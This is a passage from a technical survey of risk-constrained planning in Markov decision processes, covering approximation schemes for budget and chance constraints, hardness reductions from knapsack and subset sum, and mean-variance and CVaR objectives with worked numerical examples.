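Finding the best deterministic policy within a budget is NP-hard, and under a strict budget, allowing randomization does not help. But many of the hardness proofs reduce from the knapsack problem, which is easy to approximate. Ibarra and Kim published the first FPTAS for it in 1975, according to *Approximation Schemes for Multiperiod Binary Knapsack Problems* (2021). Jeremy McMahan has adapted the idea to MDPs in two ways. His 2024 scheme rounds rewards and returns a policy that always stays within budget but may be worth slightly less than the best one that does. His 2025 scheme rounds costs instead, so the policy may exceed the budget slightly but is worth at least as much as the best one within it. Both schemes plan over a finite horizon $H$ and return policies that depend on some information about the past.

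### Value demands

McMahan's 2024 scheme reverses the problem to remove the cyclic dependency between decisions in different states. The planner sets a demand $v$ on the expected reward and looks for the lowest-cost deterministic policy that meets it. The best value within the budget is then the largest demand that the planner can meet at a cost of at most $B$.

The demand becomes part of the state. In state $s$ with demand $v$, the planner chooses an action $a$ and also a demand $v_{s'}$ for every possible next state $s'$. Let $p_{s'}$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to $s'$. For an expected-cost constraint, the lowest cost from step $h$ on is

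$$\bar C_h(s,v) = \min_{a,\,(v_{s'})} \Big\{ c_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\, \bar C_{h+1}(s', v_{s'}) \Big\} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\, v_{s'} \ge v - r_h(s,a).$$

After the last step, a demand of zero or less has zero cost, and a positive demand has infinite cost because no rewards remain to meet it. Once the planner has set a demand for each next state, it can solve each state's problem independently by meeting that demand at minimum cost. To execute the policy, the planner tracks one extra number, the current demand, which becomes $v_{s'}$ when the process moves to $s'$.

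This example adds a start state to the knapsack MDP with values 10, 6 and 5, weights 5, 4 and 3, and capacity 7. From the start state, one of the three items is drawn uniformly at random. The table gives the least weight for each demand at the start state, with weights and demands multiplied by three to avoid fractions.

| Total demand | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 16 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
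| Least total weight | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 |

For a total demand of 11, the planner assigns demands of 0, 6 and 5 to the three item states, which uses the full capacity of 7. The next possible total, 15, needs a weight of 8, so 11 is the optimum.

The scheme needs only a small change to handle strict budgets. For an almost-sure constraint, the planner uses the highest cost among the possible next states instead of the average. For an anytime constraint, it also replaces a negative future cost with zero, since later negative costs cannot undo an earlier violation. The scheme works for any cost that an algorithm can compute backward in time and, within each step, one next state at a time.

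### One update is a knapsack problem

This recursion can still take exponential time because of the number of possible demands and the number of ways to distribute each demand over the next states. For an MDP with only two states, two actions and five steps, McMahan's bound on the number of different values is $2^{31}$, or about two billion. Distributing a demand is also hard. Suppose the demand on each next state can be either zero or some positive amount. Finding the minimum-cost combination that adds up to at least $v$ is then the minimization form of the knapsack problem, so even a single update is NP-hard.

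McMahan handles the distribution with a second dynamic program inside each update. It numbers the next states and goes through them in order, keeping track of the value $u$ promised so far. If $G_t(u)$ is the least cost that states $t, t+1, \dots, |S|$ must still add, then

$$G_t(u) = \min_{v_t} \Big\{ p_t\,\bar C_{h+1}(t,v_t) + G_{t+1}\big(u + p_t\,v_t\big) \Big\}.$$

The computation starts from $u = r_h(s,a)$. At the end, $G_{|S|+1}(u)$ is zero if $u \ge v$ and infinite otherwise. In the example, the promised total is 0 or 10 after the first item state, 0, 6, 10 or 16 after the second, and one of eight values after the third. The number of possible totals can double with every state, as in an exact table for the knapsack problem, and rounding keeps it small in the same way.

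### Rounding rewards and leaving costs alone

The scheme rounds every demand and every promised total down to a multiple of

$$\ell = \frac{\varepsilon}{H(|S|+1)+1}.$$

Each step then loses at most $|S|+1$ units, one from rounding the demands and one for each next state from rounding the promised total. Over $H$ steps the loss is at most $H(|S|+1)$ units, and rounding the initial demand adds at most one more, so the total loss is at most $\varepsilon$.

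The planner also accepts choices that miss a demand by up to $|S|+1$ units, so that rounding never rules out the best policy's choices. The minimum cost in the rounded problem is therefore no more than the best policy's cost in the original problem. Since the scheme never rounds costs, the policy it returns never exceeds the budget. If meeting even the lowest demand costs more than $B$, no feasible policy exists.

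The running time is proportional to $H^7|S|^5|A|\,r_{\max}^3/\varepsilon^3$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. A refined version, which computes the update for all demands at once, reduces this to $H^5|S|^4|A|\,r_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$. For the earlier MDP with 10 states, 3 actions and 20 steps, with rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.2 (1% of the largest possible total), the refined bound is about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ operations, ignoring constant factors. Bellman's recurrence for the same MDP without a budget needs about 6,000 multiplications.

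These bounds are polynomial in $r_{\max}$ itself, so they are useful only if the rewards are moderate in size. If all rewards are nonnegative, the planner can instead round to powers of a fixed number slightly above 1. This loses at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, and the running time grows only with the logarithm of the rewards. McMahan notes that some such condition on the rewards is unavoidable, because the knapsack problem with arbitrary values has no additive approximation.

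### Budgets in place of demands

With several constraints, "the cheapest policy that meets the demand" is no longer well defined, because one policy may use less fuel and another less time. McMahan's 2025 scheme therefore keeps the reward as the objective and hands out budgets. In state $s$ with budget $b$, the planner chooses an action and a budget $b_{s'}$ for each next state, which again has probability $p_{s'}$:

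$$\bar V_h(s,b) = \max_{a,\,(b_{s'})} \Big\{ r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\, \bar V_{h+1}(s', b_{s'}) \Big\}.$$

The type of constraint determines which budgets the planner may hand out.

| Constraint | Condition on the budgets |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | $c_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\, b_{s'} \le b$ |
| Almost-sure | $c_h(s,a) + \max_{s'} b_{s'} \le b$ |
| Anytime | $c_h(s,a) + \max(0, \max_{s'} b_{s'}) \le b$ |
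| Chance | As for expected cost, with a starting budget of $\delta$ |

The maxima range only over next states with positive probability. For a chance constraint, the planner first includes the running total in the state and assigns a cost of 1 at the last step if the total exceeds $B$. The expected cost is then the probability of exceeding $B$, so the budgets the planner allocates are probabilities.

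With $m$ constraints, $b$ is a list of $m$ budgets, each with its own rule. A planner can therefore require that trips take at most 40 minutes on average, that the car never runs out of fuel, and that tolls exceed a given sum on at most 5% of days. McMahan gave the first polynomial-time approximation for such mixtures, for several expected-cost constraints on a deterministic policy, and for chance constraints on accumulated costs. The guarantee also holds for randomized policies, where small linear programs replace the choice of a single action and budget.

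Distributing a budget over the next states is again a knapsack problem, which a second dynamic program solves state by state. This time the scheme rounds budgets and partial costs up to multiples of $\varepsilon/(1+(|S|+1)H)$ and allows a small excess at each step. It never excludes a choice that the best feasible policy makes, so the policy it finds has at least as high a value. The excesses add up, but the total cost exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$.

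In the knapsack example, if the planner rounds the weights 5, 4 and 3 down to the even numbers 4, 4 and 2, the first and third items appear to weigh 6. This is within the capacity of 7, so the planner takes them. They are worth 15, more than the true optimum of 11, but they actually weigh 8, one unit over the capacity. In McMahan's own test on knapsack instances, the textbook FPTAS always respected the budget, while the 2025 scheme almost always did and was faster.

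The running time is proportional to

$$H^{6m+1}\,|S|^{4m+2}\,|A|\left(\frac{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{3m},$$

where $c_{\max}$ and $c_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest cost of a step. The number of constraints appears in the exponents because the table needs an entry for every combination of $m$ rounded budgets. In the MDP with 10 states and 20 steps, with step costs between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the bound is about $5 \times 10^{17}$ operations for one constraint and $4 \times 10^{31}$ for two.

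No algorithm can handle an unlimited number of constraints in polynomial time unless P = NP. McMahan proves this with Hamiltonian paths, which visit every node of a graph exactly once. The planner has just enough steps to visit each of the graph's $n$ nodes once, and each node has a constraint that requires a visit. Allowing each constraint to be missed by less than 1 does not make the problem easier, because a deterministic policy visits each node a whole number of times. Scaling up the costs extends the result to larger tolerances. The result does not apply to the linear program for expected costs because that program lets the planner randomize. A random mixture of walks can visit every node once on average even when no single walk does.

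### Exact and relaxed feasibility

McMahan wrote in 2024 that problems with a chance constraint, or with more than one of the other constraints, are provably inapproximable. McMahan's 2025 paper gives a polynomial-time approximation for all of these problems. Both statements are correct because the two papers define approximation differently.

The 2024 definition requires a policy that satisfies the constraint exactly, so an algorithm that meets it must find a feasible policy whenever one exists, even if that policy's value is poor. Deciding whether one exists is intractable for a chance constraint on a total and NP-hard for two expected-cost constraints on a deterministic policy, even when a lower reward is acceptable.

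The 2025 definition also relaxes the constraint. For a chance constraint, the algorithm must find a policy with

$$\Pr(C > B + \varepsilon) \le \delta + \varepsilon,$$

or correctly report that no policy meets the original limits. If the original problem is infeasible but the relaxed one is feasible, it may give either answer. This removes precisely the hard cases, in which feasibility depends on whether some numbers add up to exactly $B$ or slightly more. An earlier example of the same exchange is in *Stochastic Combinatorial Optimization via Poisson Approximation* (2012), which gives an FPTAS for a knapsack with random item sizes and unlimited copies of each item, provided that the capacity may grow by $\varepsilon$.

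Several exact budgets are less of a problem when a feasible solution is obvious. An empty knapsack satisfies any number of weight limits, so the only difficulty is finding a good selection. A second limit still makes approximation harder. *Tight Approximation Results for Matroid Optimization with a Linear Constraint* (2026) notes that, under standard assumptions, no approximation scheme for two budgets can keep the exponent of the input size fixed as accuracy increases, which rules out an FPTAS.

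A planner who cannot accept any overrun can round in the opposite direction. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* rounds the budget down and every cost up, so a policy that passes the rounded test also satisfies the original chance constraint. But the guarantee on the policy's value is weaker, because it compares the policy only with others that pass the rounded test with some margin. In the knapsack example, rounding this way to even numbers gives weights of 6, 4 and 4 and a capacity of 6. The planner then takes only the first item, for a value of 10, and misses the optimum because the optimum's weight exactly equals the original capacity. The paper also assumes a solver for the rounded problem without claiming that it runs in polynomial time.

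### Why the Hamiltonian-cycle reduction does not apply

Feinberg's reduction rules out an FPTAS for stationary deterministic policies under a single expected-cost constraint, yet McMahan's 2024 scheme is an FPTAS for deterministic policies under the same type of constraint. The results are compatible because the scheme's policies also depend on time and the current demand, and its benchmark is the best history-dependent deterministic policy.

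In the earlier example with five nodes, a stationary deterministic policy gives 2.44 discounted visits to node 1 only if it follows a Hamiltonian cycle. But if the graph has arcs in both directions between nodes 4 and 5, a planner who counts steps can also get 2.44 discounted visits by repeating 1→4→5→4→5→1, which returns to node 1 every five steps without visiting nodes 2 or 3.

An infinite horizon is a smaller obstacle because, with discounting, the planner can stop planning once the total of all later rewards is negligible, which makes the horizon finite. To respect the budget exactly, the 2024 scheme then requires a zero-cost action in every state from that point on.

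*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) shows the same contrast between policy classes in a related problem. After every possible history, the expected discounted future cost must stay within a limit that depends on the current state. In the paper's example, the process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3, where one action earns 1 and costs 1. The limit is 0 in state 1 and 1 in the other states. A stationary policy can never use the profitable action, because runs from state 1 would break their limit. A history-dependent policy can use it only in runs that started in state 2, for an expected discounted reward of $\gamma/2$.

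For this problem, finding a nearly optimal stationary policy is NP-hard even when small constant errors are allowed in both the value and the limits. If policies can depend on history, Gan and Mandal's algorithm finds one arbitrarily close to the optimum in polynomial time, with small violations of the limits. It keeps a target for future reward and cost and splits it into new targets for the next states, much as McMahan's planner does with demands. A full table of the policy could be exponentially large, but the algorithm computes action probabilities only for the history that occurs.

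### Markov policies under local transitions

Some applications need a policy that specifies one action for each state and time. Majid Khonji's scheme in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* produces such Markov policies. They satisfy the constraint exactly and have at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the value of the best such policy. The constraint can limit an expected cost or the probability of entering a failure state, and all rewards and costs must be nonnegative.

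The scheme requires local transitions, meaning each state shares possible future states with at most a constant number of other states at the same time step. To see why sharing matters, suppose two equally likely states both lead to a third, where the planner can earn 10 at a cost of 10, and the expected cost may not exceed 5. A planner with memory can use the random past as a coin flip, collecting the reward only if it came from the first state, and earn 5 on average. A deterministic Markov policy must act the same way in both cases, so it earns nothing. In McMahan's terms, the two predecessors would require different demands at the same state.

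If no two states at the same time step can lead to the same later state, the possible runs form a tree. Each state then receives its demand from a single predecessor, so one action per state and time is enough. Like McMahan's 2024 scheme, Khonji's algorithm minimizes the cost or risk for each rounded value, and it solves a knapsack problem in every update. The rounding unit is proportional to $1/k$ when $k$ steps remain, so rounding is finest at the start. The errors form a harmonic series, whose sum grows only logarithmically with the horizon.

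When a few states can lead to the same later states, the algorithm plans for them jointly. It uses a table with one dimension per state, so the number of such states must be constant. Khonji proves the tree case in detail and only sketches this extension. Requiring a constant number is a severe restriction in practice, because most places on a map or road network can be reached from many others.

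### Rare disasters

Suppose the total damage in a run may exceed $B$ with probability at most $\delta = 10^{-6}$. The 2025 guarantee allows a probability of up to $\delta + \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the damage could exceed $B$ in about 1% of runs, ten thousand times the limit. To guarantee a probability of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$, the planner must choose $\varepsilon \le 10^{-7}$.

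With $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, the factor $1/\varepsilon^3$ in the running-time bound for one constraint is $10^{21}$. At a billion operations per second, that factor alone corresponds to more than 30,000 years. If the same $\varepsilon$ also limits the overrun of $B$, the number of running totals in the state grows with $1/\varepsilon$, and the whole bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^9$. The scheme's running time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ but exponential in the number of digits of the risk limit, because $10^{-7}$ takes only about 24 bits to write down.

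With a single chance constraint, however, the planner can avoid rounding probabilities altogether. It is enough to round the costs. Let the planner round each step's cost down to a multiple of $\varepsilon/H$ and add the rounded running total to the state. With step costs between 0 and 1, there are about $H^2/\varepsilon$ such totals. The true total exceeds the rounded one by at most $\varepsilon$, so any policy whose rounded total exceeds $B$ with probability at most $\delta$ satisfies

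$$\Pr(C > B + \varepsilon) \le \delta.$$

Every policy that meets the original constraint also passes this rounded test, so the planner loses no value by using it. A randomized planner can use the occupancy linear program to find the best policy that passes, with $\delta = 10^{-6}$ as an ordinary binary input. A deterministic planner can apply the 2024 scheme to the enlarged MDP, which rounds rewards but computes the probability of a disaster exactly, so the only other loss is a small amount of value. In both cases $\varepsilon$ measures damage rather than probability, and a tolerance of 1% of $B$ may be acceptable.

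This works for deterministic policies only when there is one limit. If an operator limits the probability of each of two kinds of disaster to $10^{-6}$, finding a deterministic policy that exceeds neither limit is NP-hard. The planner must then either randomize or round the probabilities and accept the running time of the 2025 scheme.

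## Variance as a constraint or a penalty

A chance constraint does not account for how far a run overshoots its limit. Variance is the expected squared deviation of the total reward from its mean, so it includes the size of deviations in both directions. Since Harry Markowitz made variance the standard measure of investment risk in 1952, planners have either limited it, requiring $\mathrm{Var}(R) \le v$, or penalized it with a weight $\lambda$, maximizing $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$.

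### Why Bellman's principle fails

The difficulty is visible in the formula

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}[R^2] - (\mathbb{E}[R])^2.$$

The squared mean is not linear in the occupancy measure, so it does not fit into the linear program for expected costs. The occupancy measure does not even determine $\mathbb{E}[R^2]$, which also depends on how rewards at different steps are correlated. In the earlier one-state example, two policies had the same occupancy measure but very different variances.

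Backward induction fails too, because the variance compares each run's total reward with a mean that depends on what the policy does in all the other runs. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) points out that, as a result, a planner that has received high rewards early on may seek losses later to keep its total close to the mean.

*The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (Piribauer, Sankur and Baier, 2022) gives a small numerical example of this. A planner collects 1 for each head until a fair coin first lands tails, and can then take or decline one more unit. With $\lambda = 1$, the possible thresholds give the following values.

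| When the planner takes the free unit | Mean | Variance | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| If the total so far is 0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| If it is at most 1 | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.56 |
| If it is at most 2 | 1.88 | 1.36 | 0.52 |
| Always | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The best policy declines free reward whenever the planner already has 2 or more.

### Zero variance and equal splits

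Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy gives a total reward with zero variance over a finite horizon, even with no requirement on the mean. They reduce from the problem of deciding whether a list of positive integers $r_1,\dots,r_n$ can be split into two groups with equal sums, which is subset sum with a target of half the total.

With probability 1/2, the process stops immediately with a total of 0. Otherwise it passes through $n$ states, and in state $i$ the planner either adds $r_i$ to the total or subtracts it. Since half of all runs end at 0, the variance is zero only if every other run also ends at 0. This requires the added values and the subtracted values to have equal sums.

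For the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 4, the planner can add 3 and 4 and subtract 5 and 2 to get 0, so zero variance is possible. The numbers 1, 2 and 4 have an odd sum, so no choice of signs gives 0. The total closest to 0 is $4 - 2 - 1 = 1$, and the lowest possible variance is 1/4.

The proof depends on the immediate stop, because without it every deterministic policy would produce a fixed total, and therefore zero variance, whatever the numbers were.

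The result holds for all policy classes because, even with memory or randomization, every sequence of actions that the planner might take has to add up to 0. It also rules out any polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the lowest variance within a constant factor, unless P = NP. For example, an algorithm that guaranteed at most 1,000 times the lowest variance would have to find a policy with zero variance whenever one exists.

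### Policies that cannot see the running total

The reduction from equal splits needs large numbers. For Markov policies, which cannot depend on the running total, Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove strong NP-hardness even when every reward is 1, 0 or −1. They reduce from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies a list of clauses such as "$x_2$ or not $x_4$ or $x_5$".

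1. With $m$ clauses, the process either stops at 0 or moves to one of $m$ clause states, each with probability $1/(m+1)$.
2. In a clause state, the planner picks one of the clause's three literals. The reward is 1 if the literal is a plain variable and −1 if it is a negated one. The process moves to a state for that variable.
3. In the variable's state, the planner collects either 1 or −1, and the process stops.

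Zero variance again requires every total to be 0. The planner must collect −1 ("true") after a plain variable and 1 ("false") after a negated one. But it cannot see which clause led to the variable's state, so it must make the same choice there every time. If one clause relies on $x_4$ and another on not $x_4$, some runs end with a total of 2 or −2. Zero variance is therefore possible exactly when a single assignment satisfies all clauses.

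A planner that sees its running total can solve every such instance trivially by collecting a reward that cancels that total. The extra information removes the strong hardness, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis also show that it can improve the achievable trade-off between mean and variance.

### A linear program over running totals

If the planner can use its running total, linear programming becomes possible again on a larger model. Let $z_t(s,w,a)$ be the probability that at time $t$ the process is in state $s$ with running total $w$ and the planner takes action $a$. These variables satisfy flow equations like those of the occupancy program. If $z_H(s,w)$ is the probability of finishing in state $s$ with total $w$, then

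$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_{s,w} w\,z_H(s,w), \qquad \mathbb{E}[R^2] = \sum_{s,w} w^2 z_H(s,w).$$

Both are now linear. With whole-number rewards between $-K$ and $K$, there are at most $2KH+1$ running totals, so the program's size is pseudo-polynomial.

The attainable pairs $(\mathbb{E}[R], \mathbb{E}[R^2])$ form a convex polygon. To find the lowest variance at a prescribed mean $m$, the planner solves one linear program that minimizes $\mathbb{E}[R^2]$ at that mean, then subtracts $m^2$. Finding the lowest variance when the mean must be at least $m$ is harder, because the attainable pairs of mean and variance need not form a convex set. For example, a sure payoff of 0 and a sure payoff of 10 both have zero variance, but a fair coin toss between them has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25.

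Mannor and Tsitsiklis therefore search the polygon in strips. They divide the possible means into short intervals, find the smallest $\mathbb{E}[R^2]$ in each by linear programming, and subtract the square of the mean at the interval's end to estimate the lowest variance there. The answer is the smallest estimate among the intervals that meet the required mean. If $v^*(m)$ is the true minimum for a mean of at least $m$, the computed value $\hat v(m)$ satisfies

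$$v^*(m-\nu) - \varepsilon \;\le\; \hat v(m) \;\le\; v^*(m+\nu) + \varepsilon.$$

The method is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ if the required mean may also shift by $\nu$. Its running time is polynomial in $K$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\nu$, and rounding extends the method to fractional rewards.

The guarantee requires a lot of computation. With 10 states, 3 actions, 20 steps, rewards between −10 and 10 and both tolerances equal to 1, the proof uses about 240,000 intervals, and each linear program has up to 240,000 variables. Mannor and Tsitsiklis expect a different method to be faster in practice. It works backward in time, computing a polygon of attainable pairs for every state and running total, and simplifies each polygon to keep the number of corners small.

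An exact pseudo-polynomial algorithm can decide whether zero variance is achievable. For each possible total reward $k$, it uses backward recursion to check whether the planner can guarantee a total of exactly $k$ whatever the chance outcomes. Mannor and Tsitsiklis left open whether an exact pseudo-polynomial algorithm exists for finding the lowest variance in general. Finding the highest variance is easier. It can be done in pseudo-polynomial time by maximizing a concave function over the polygon of achievable means and second moments.

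### A price on variance

Piribauer and colleagues study the priced version, $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$, for nonnegative rewards collected until a goal. Here some deterministic policy is always optimal. If the planner follows one policy with probability $p$ and another otherwise, with means $m_1, m_2$ and variances $v_1, v_2$, the variance of the mixture is

$$p\,v_1 + (1-p)\,v_2 + p(1-p)(m_1-m_2)^2.$$

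The mean of the mixture is just the average of the two means, so mixing brings no gain to offset the last term.

Deciding whether the best value reaches a given threshold is EXPTIME-hard, and PSPACE-hard if the process never returns to a state. The proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether a planner can make the total exactly $T$ with probability 1, which is hard by Haase and Kiefer's results. As in the equal-split reduction, a branch with a known total fixes the target. With probability 1/2 the process goes straight to the goal with total $T$, and otherwise it enters the original MDP. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the value can be at least $T$ only if the variance is zero.

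Piribauer and colleagues prove an upper bound by computing a saturation point, a running total of reward above which every optimal policy minimizes the expected further reward. The planner only needs to track totals up to this point, but the saturation point can be exponential in the size of the MDP. An optimal policy can therefore be written as a table of exponential length. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess and check this table in exponential time, so the threshold problem is in NEXPTIME, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. Trying all tables finds the optimum in exponential space.

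It is not known whether the problem can be solved in exponential time. Its natural formulation is an exponentially large system of quadratic inequalities, whereas similar problems with linear inequalities can be solved in exponential time. If rewards can be negative, there may be no saturation point.

A variance penalty cannot replace every variance constraint. Suppose three options have means 0, 4 and 10 and variances 0, 3 and 5. If the variance may be at most 3, the best choice is the option with mean 4. But no penalty weight $\lambda$ makes that option maximize the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. It does at least as well as the option with mean 10 only if $\lambda$ is at least 3, and at least as well as the option with mean 0 only if $\lambda$ is at most 4/3.

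### When the mean is fixed in every state

Planning takes polynomial time if variance only breaks ties among policies with the highest mean. Let $\mu_s$ be the highest expected total from state $s$ until the goal. Piribauer and colleagues delete all actions that do not achieve $\mu_s$, after which every remaining policy that reaches the goal has the same mean from every state. The lowest variance then satisfies

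$$V_s = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\Big[\big(r(s,a) + \mu_{s'} - \mu_s\big)^2 + V_{s'}\Big].$$

The squared term measures the surprise of one step, the change in the expected final total once the next state is known. Minimizing variance is therefore an ordinary planning problem whose loss at each step is the squared surprise, and some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. This result also holds for negative rewards.

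The mean can also be fixed below its maximum. Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prescribes an expected discounted reward for every state and allows only the actions consistent with it. Variance then becomes an ordinary discounted objective with discount factor $\gamma^2$, which policy iteration can minimize. The requirement is restrictive because two actions in the same state are both allowed only if they give exactly the same expected discounted reward, so there may be only one policy to choose from.

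These results are consistent with the NP-hardness of planning with a prescribed mean, because Mannor and Tsitsiklis fix the mean only at the start. In their reduction, the planner also has to choose the means of all later states, which requires solving the problem of splitting the numbers.

### Penalties that spare good outcomes

Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, regard the incentive to give up reward after good luck as a flaw in the objective. They compare variance with three other penalties, again for nonnegative rewards.

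| Penalty, times $\lambda$ | After enough good luck, the planner | Optimal policies | Finding the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | minimizes further reward | deterministic | exponential space, EXPTIME-hard |
| Semi-variance: squared shortfalls below the mean | may have to minimize it | may have to randomize | not studied |
| Mean absolute deviation, $\lambda \le 1/2$ | maximizes further reward | may have to randomize | quadratic program of exponential size, PP-hard |
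| Shortfall below a fixed threshold | maximizes further reward | deterministic | pseudo-polynomial time, PP-hard |

Replacing variance with semi-variance, which ignores totals above the mean, does not remove the problem. Extra reward in lucky runs raises the mean, so the unlucky runs fall further short of it. If the average shortfall exceeds $1/(2\lambda)$, the increase in the penalty outweighs the gain in the mean.

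Mean absolute deviation avoids the problem when $\lambda \le 1/2$. Adding $x$ to lucky runs with total probability $p$ raises the mean by $px$ and the mean absolute deviation by at most $2px$, so the planner never loses by accepting the extra reward. A penalty based on a fixed threshold is simpler still, because it depends only on the run's own total.

Evaluating the mean-absolute-deviation or threshold objective is PP-hard even for Markov chains without loops, whereas a fixed policy's variance takes polynomial time to compute. The threshold penalty nevertheless has a pseudo-polynomial planning algorithm, while variance is hard to optimize.

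### Variance of long-run averages

With long-run average rewards, "stable" can mean that the average varies little between runs or that the reward varies little within a run. *Trading Performance for Stability in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a video stream that delivers 6 megabits every third second and nothing in between. Every viewer gets 2 megabits per second on average, so the averages don't vary between runs, but the video stutters. If half the viewers always get 1 megabit per second and the other half always get 3, every stream is smooth but the service is unequal.

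Brázdil and colleagues therefore define three measures. Global variance measures how much the average reward varies between runs. Local variance measures how much the rewards within a run vary around that run's average, and hybrid variance measures how much they vary around the expected average over all runs. The global, local and hybrid variances are 0, 8 and 8 for the stuttering stream, and 1, 0 and 1 for the unequal service.

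The table gives upper bounds for randomized policies with memory. The exact problem is to decide whether a policy can reach a given mean while keeping the variance (or its expected value, for local and hybrid variance) below a given limit.

| Variance | Exact problem | Approximation | Requiring zero variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | PSPACE | pseudo-polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Local | NP | NP | polynomial time |
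| Hybrid | NP | polynomial time | polynomial time |

Deciding whether a policy can achieve zero variance is NP-hard for total rewards but takes polynomial time for long-run average rewards, because early rewards do not affect the average and so do not have to cancel exactly.

### Guessing the mean

Several recent algorithms use the fact that the average squared distance from a number $y$ is smallest when $y$ is the mean, so $\mathrm{Var}(R) = \min_y \mathbb{E}[(R-y)^2]$. The priced problem becomes

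$$\max_y \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[R - \lambda (R-y)^2\big].$$

For a fixed target $y$, the inner problem is ordinary planning with the running total in the state. In the free-unit example with $\lambda = 1$, taking the unit at total $n$ changes the objective by $2(y-n)$, so the planner should take it whenever $n$ is below $y$.

Trying evenly spaced targets for the mean bounds the loss. If a target differs from the optimal policy's mean by $h$, the best policy for that target loses at most $\lambda h^2$. In the earlier model with totals between −200 and 200 and $\lambda = 1$, 200 targets are enough to keep the loss at or below 1. This takes far less computation than solving the 240,000 linear programs, but it applies only to the problem with a variance penalty, not the one with a variance limit.

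*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) instead alternates between the two maximizations. Its algorithm finds the best policy for the current target, sets the target to that policy's mean, and repeats. When it starts from the policy that always takes the free unit, the target moves from 2 to the optimal 1.75 and stays there.

In general the method finds only a local optimum, which can be poor. Suppose the choice is between a sure 0 and a sure 10, with $\lambda = 1$. If the method starts with the sure 0, the target is 0, and the sure 10 appears to be worth $10 - 100 = -90$. The method therefore stops at the sure 0, although the sure 10 is better by 10 and also has zero variance.

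Xia and Yu prove that their algorithm reaches the global optimum if states and actions range over convex sets of real numbers and rewards and transitions are linear in both. Two of their three test problems meet these conditions. In the first, a four-period investment problem with three risky assets, all five starting targets led to the known optimal solution. In the second, a queue with an adjustable service rate, the algorithm also always found the global optimum. The third, a ten-period inventory problem, does not meet them. With an initial stock of 5 or more, some starting targets led only to local optima, although their values were close to the best.

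*Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Ma, 2023) gives an algorithm guaranteed to find a global optimum for a different payoff, which combines the long-run mean and variance of the reward per step. That variance is the hybrid variance of Brázdil and colleagues. The algorithm compares deterministic stationary policies and assumes that each has a single recurring set of states, so the running total is unnecessary.

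Their algorithm rules out whole ranges of means at once. For a target $y$, it adds a penalty to each policy's score equal to $\lambda$ times the squared distance between the policy's mean and $y$. Suppose the highest-scoring policy has a mean at distance $d$ from $y$. Any policy with a mean within $d$ of $y$ has an equal or smaller added penalty and still doesn't score higher, so it cannot be better on the original objective. The algorithm discards that range and tries the midpoint of a remaining one. In a long-run version of the choice between 0 and 10, the first target is 5 and the action with reward 10 scores highest, so the algorithm discards the whole range from 0 to 10 in one round.

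In the worst case, the algorithm solves $2N+1$ ordinary planning problems, where $N$ is the number of policies and is usually exponential in the number of states. Xia and Ma tested it on inventory problems with capacities from 4 to 50. With capacity 4 there are 120 policies, so the bound is 241 planning problems, but the example they show needed only 6. The objective was the mean minus 10 times the variance. Its best value was −4.50, and two other local optima had values of −5.38 and −6.38. An earlier method that guarantees only a local optimum sometimes ended at these worse solutions, and the gap between its results and the new algorithm's widened as the capacity grew.

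## Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average total reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. It measures the severity of bad outcomes without penalizing good ones. It equals the expected total reward at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the worst possible total as $\alpha$ approaches 0. According to Hau and colleagues, banking regulations have adopted it as a gold standard.

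Planning for the CVaR of accumulated rewards again requires including the running total in the state. A popular method from 2015 replaced the running total with a changing risk level, but Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that this method can return a suboptimal policy.

### When an outcome straddles the boundary

Suppose the total is 0 with probability 0.05 and 10 otherwise. The worst 10% of runs consist of the 5% that earn 0 and another 5% that earn 10, so the CVaR at level 0.1 is 5. The VaR at this level is 10, so simply averaging all outcomes at or below the VaR would incorrectly give 9.5, the plain expectation. Averaging only the outcomes strictly below the VaR would incorrectly give 0.

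The correct definition counts everything below the VaR, plus just enough of the VaR itself to fill up the fraction $\alpha$. With $v = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)$, Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, write it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac1\alpha\Big(\Pr(R<v)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid R<v] + \big(\alpha - \Pr(R<v)\big)\,v\Big).$$

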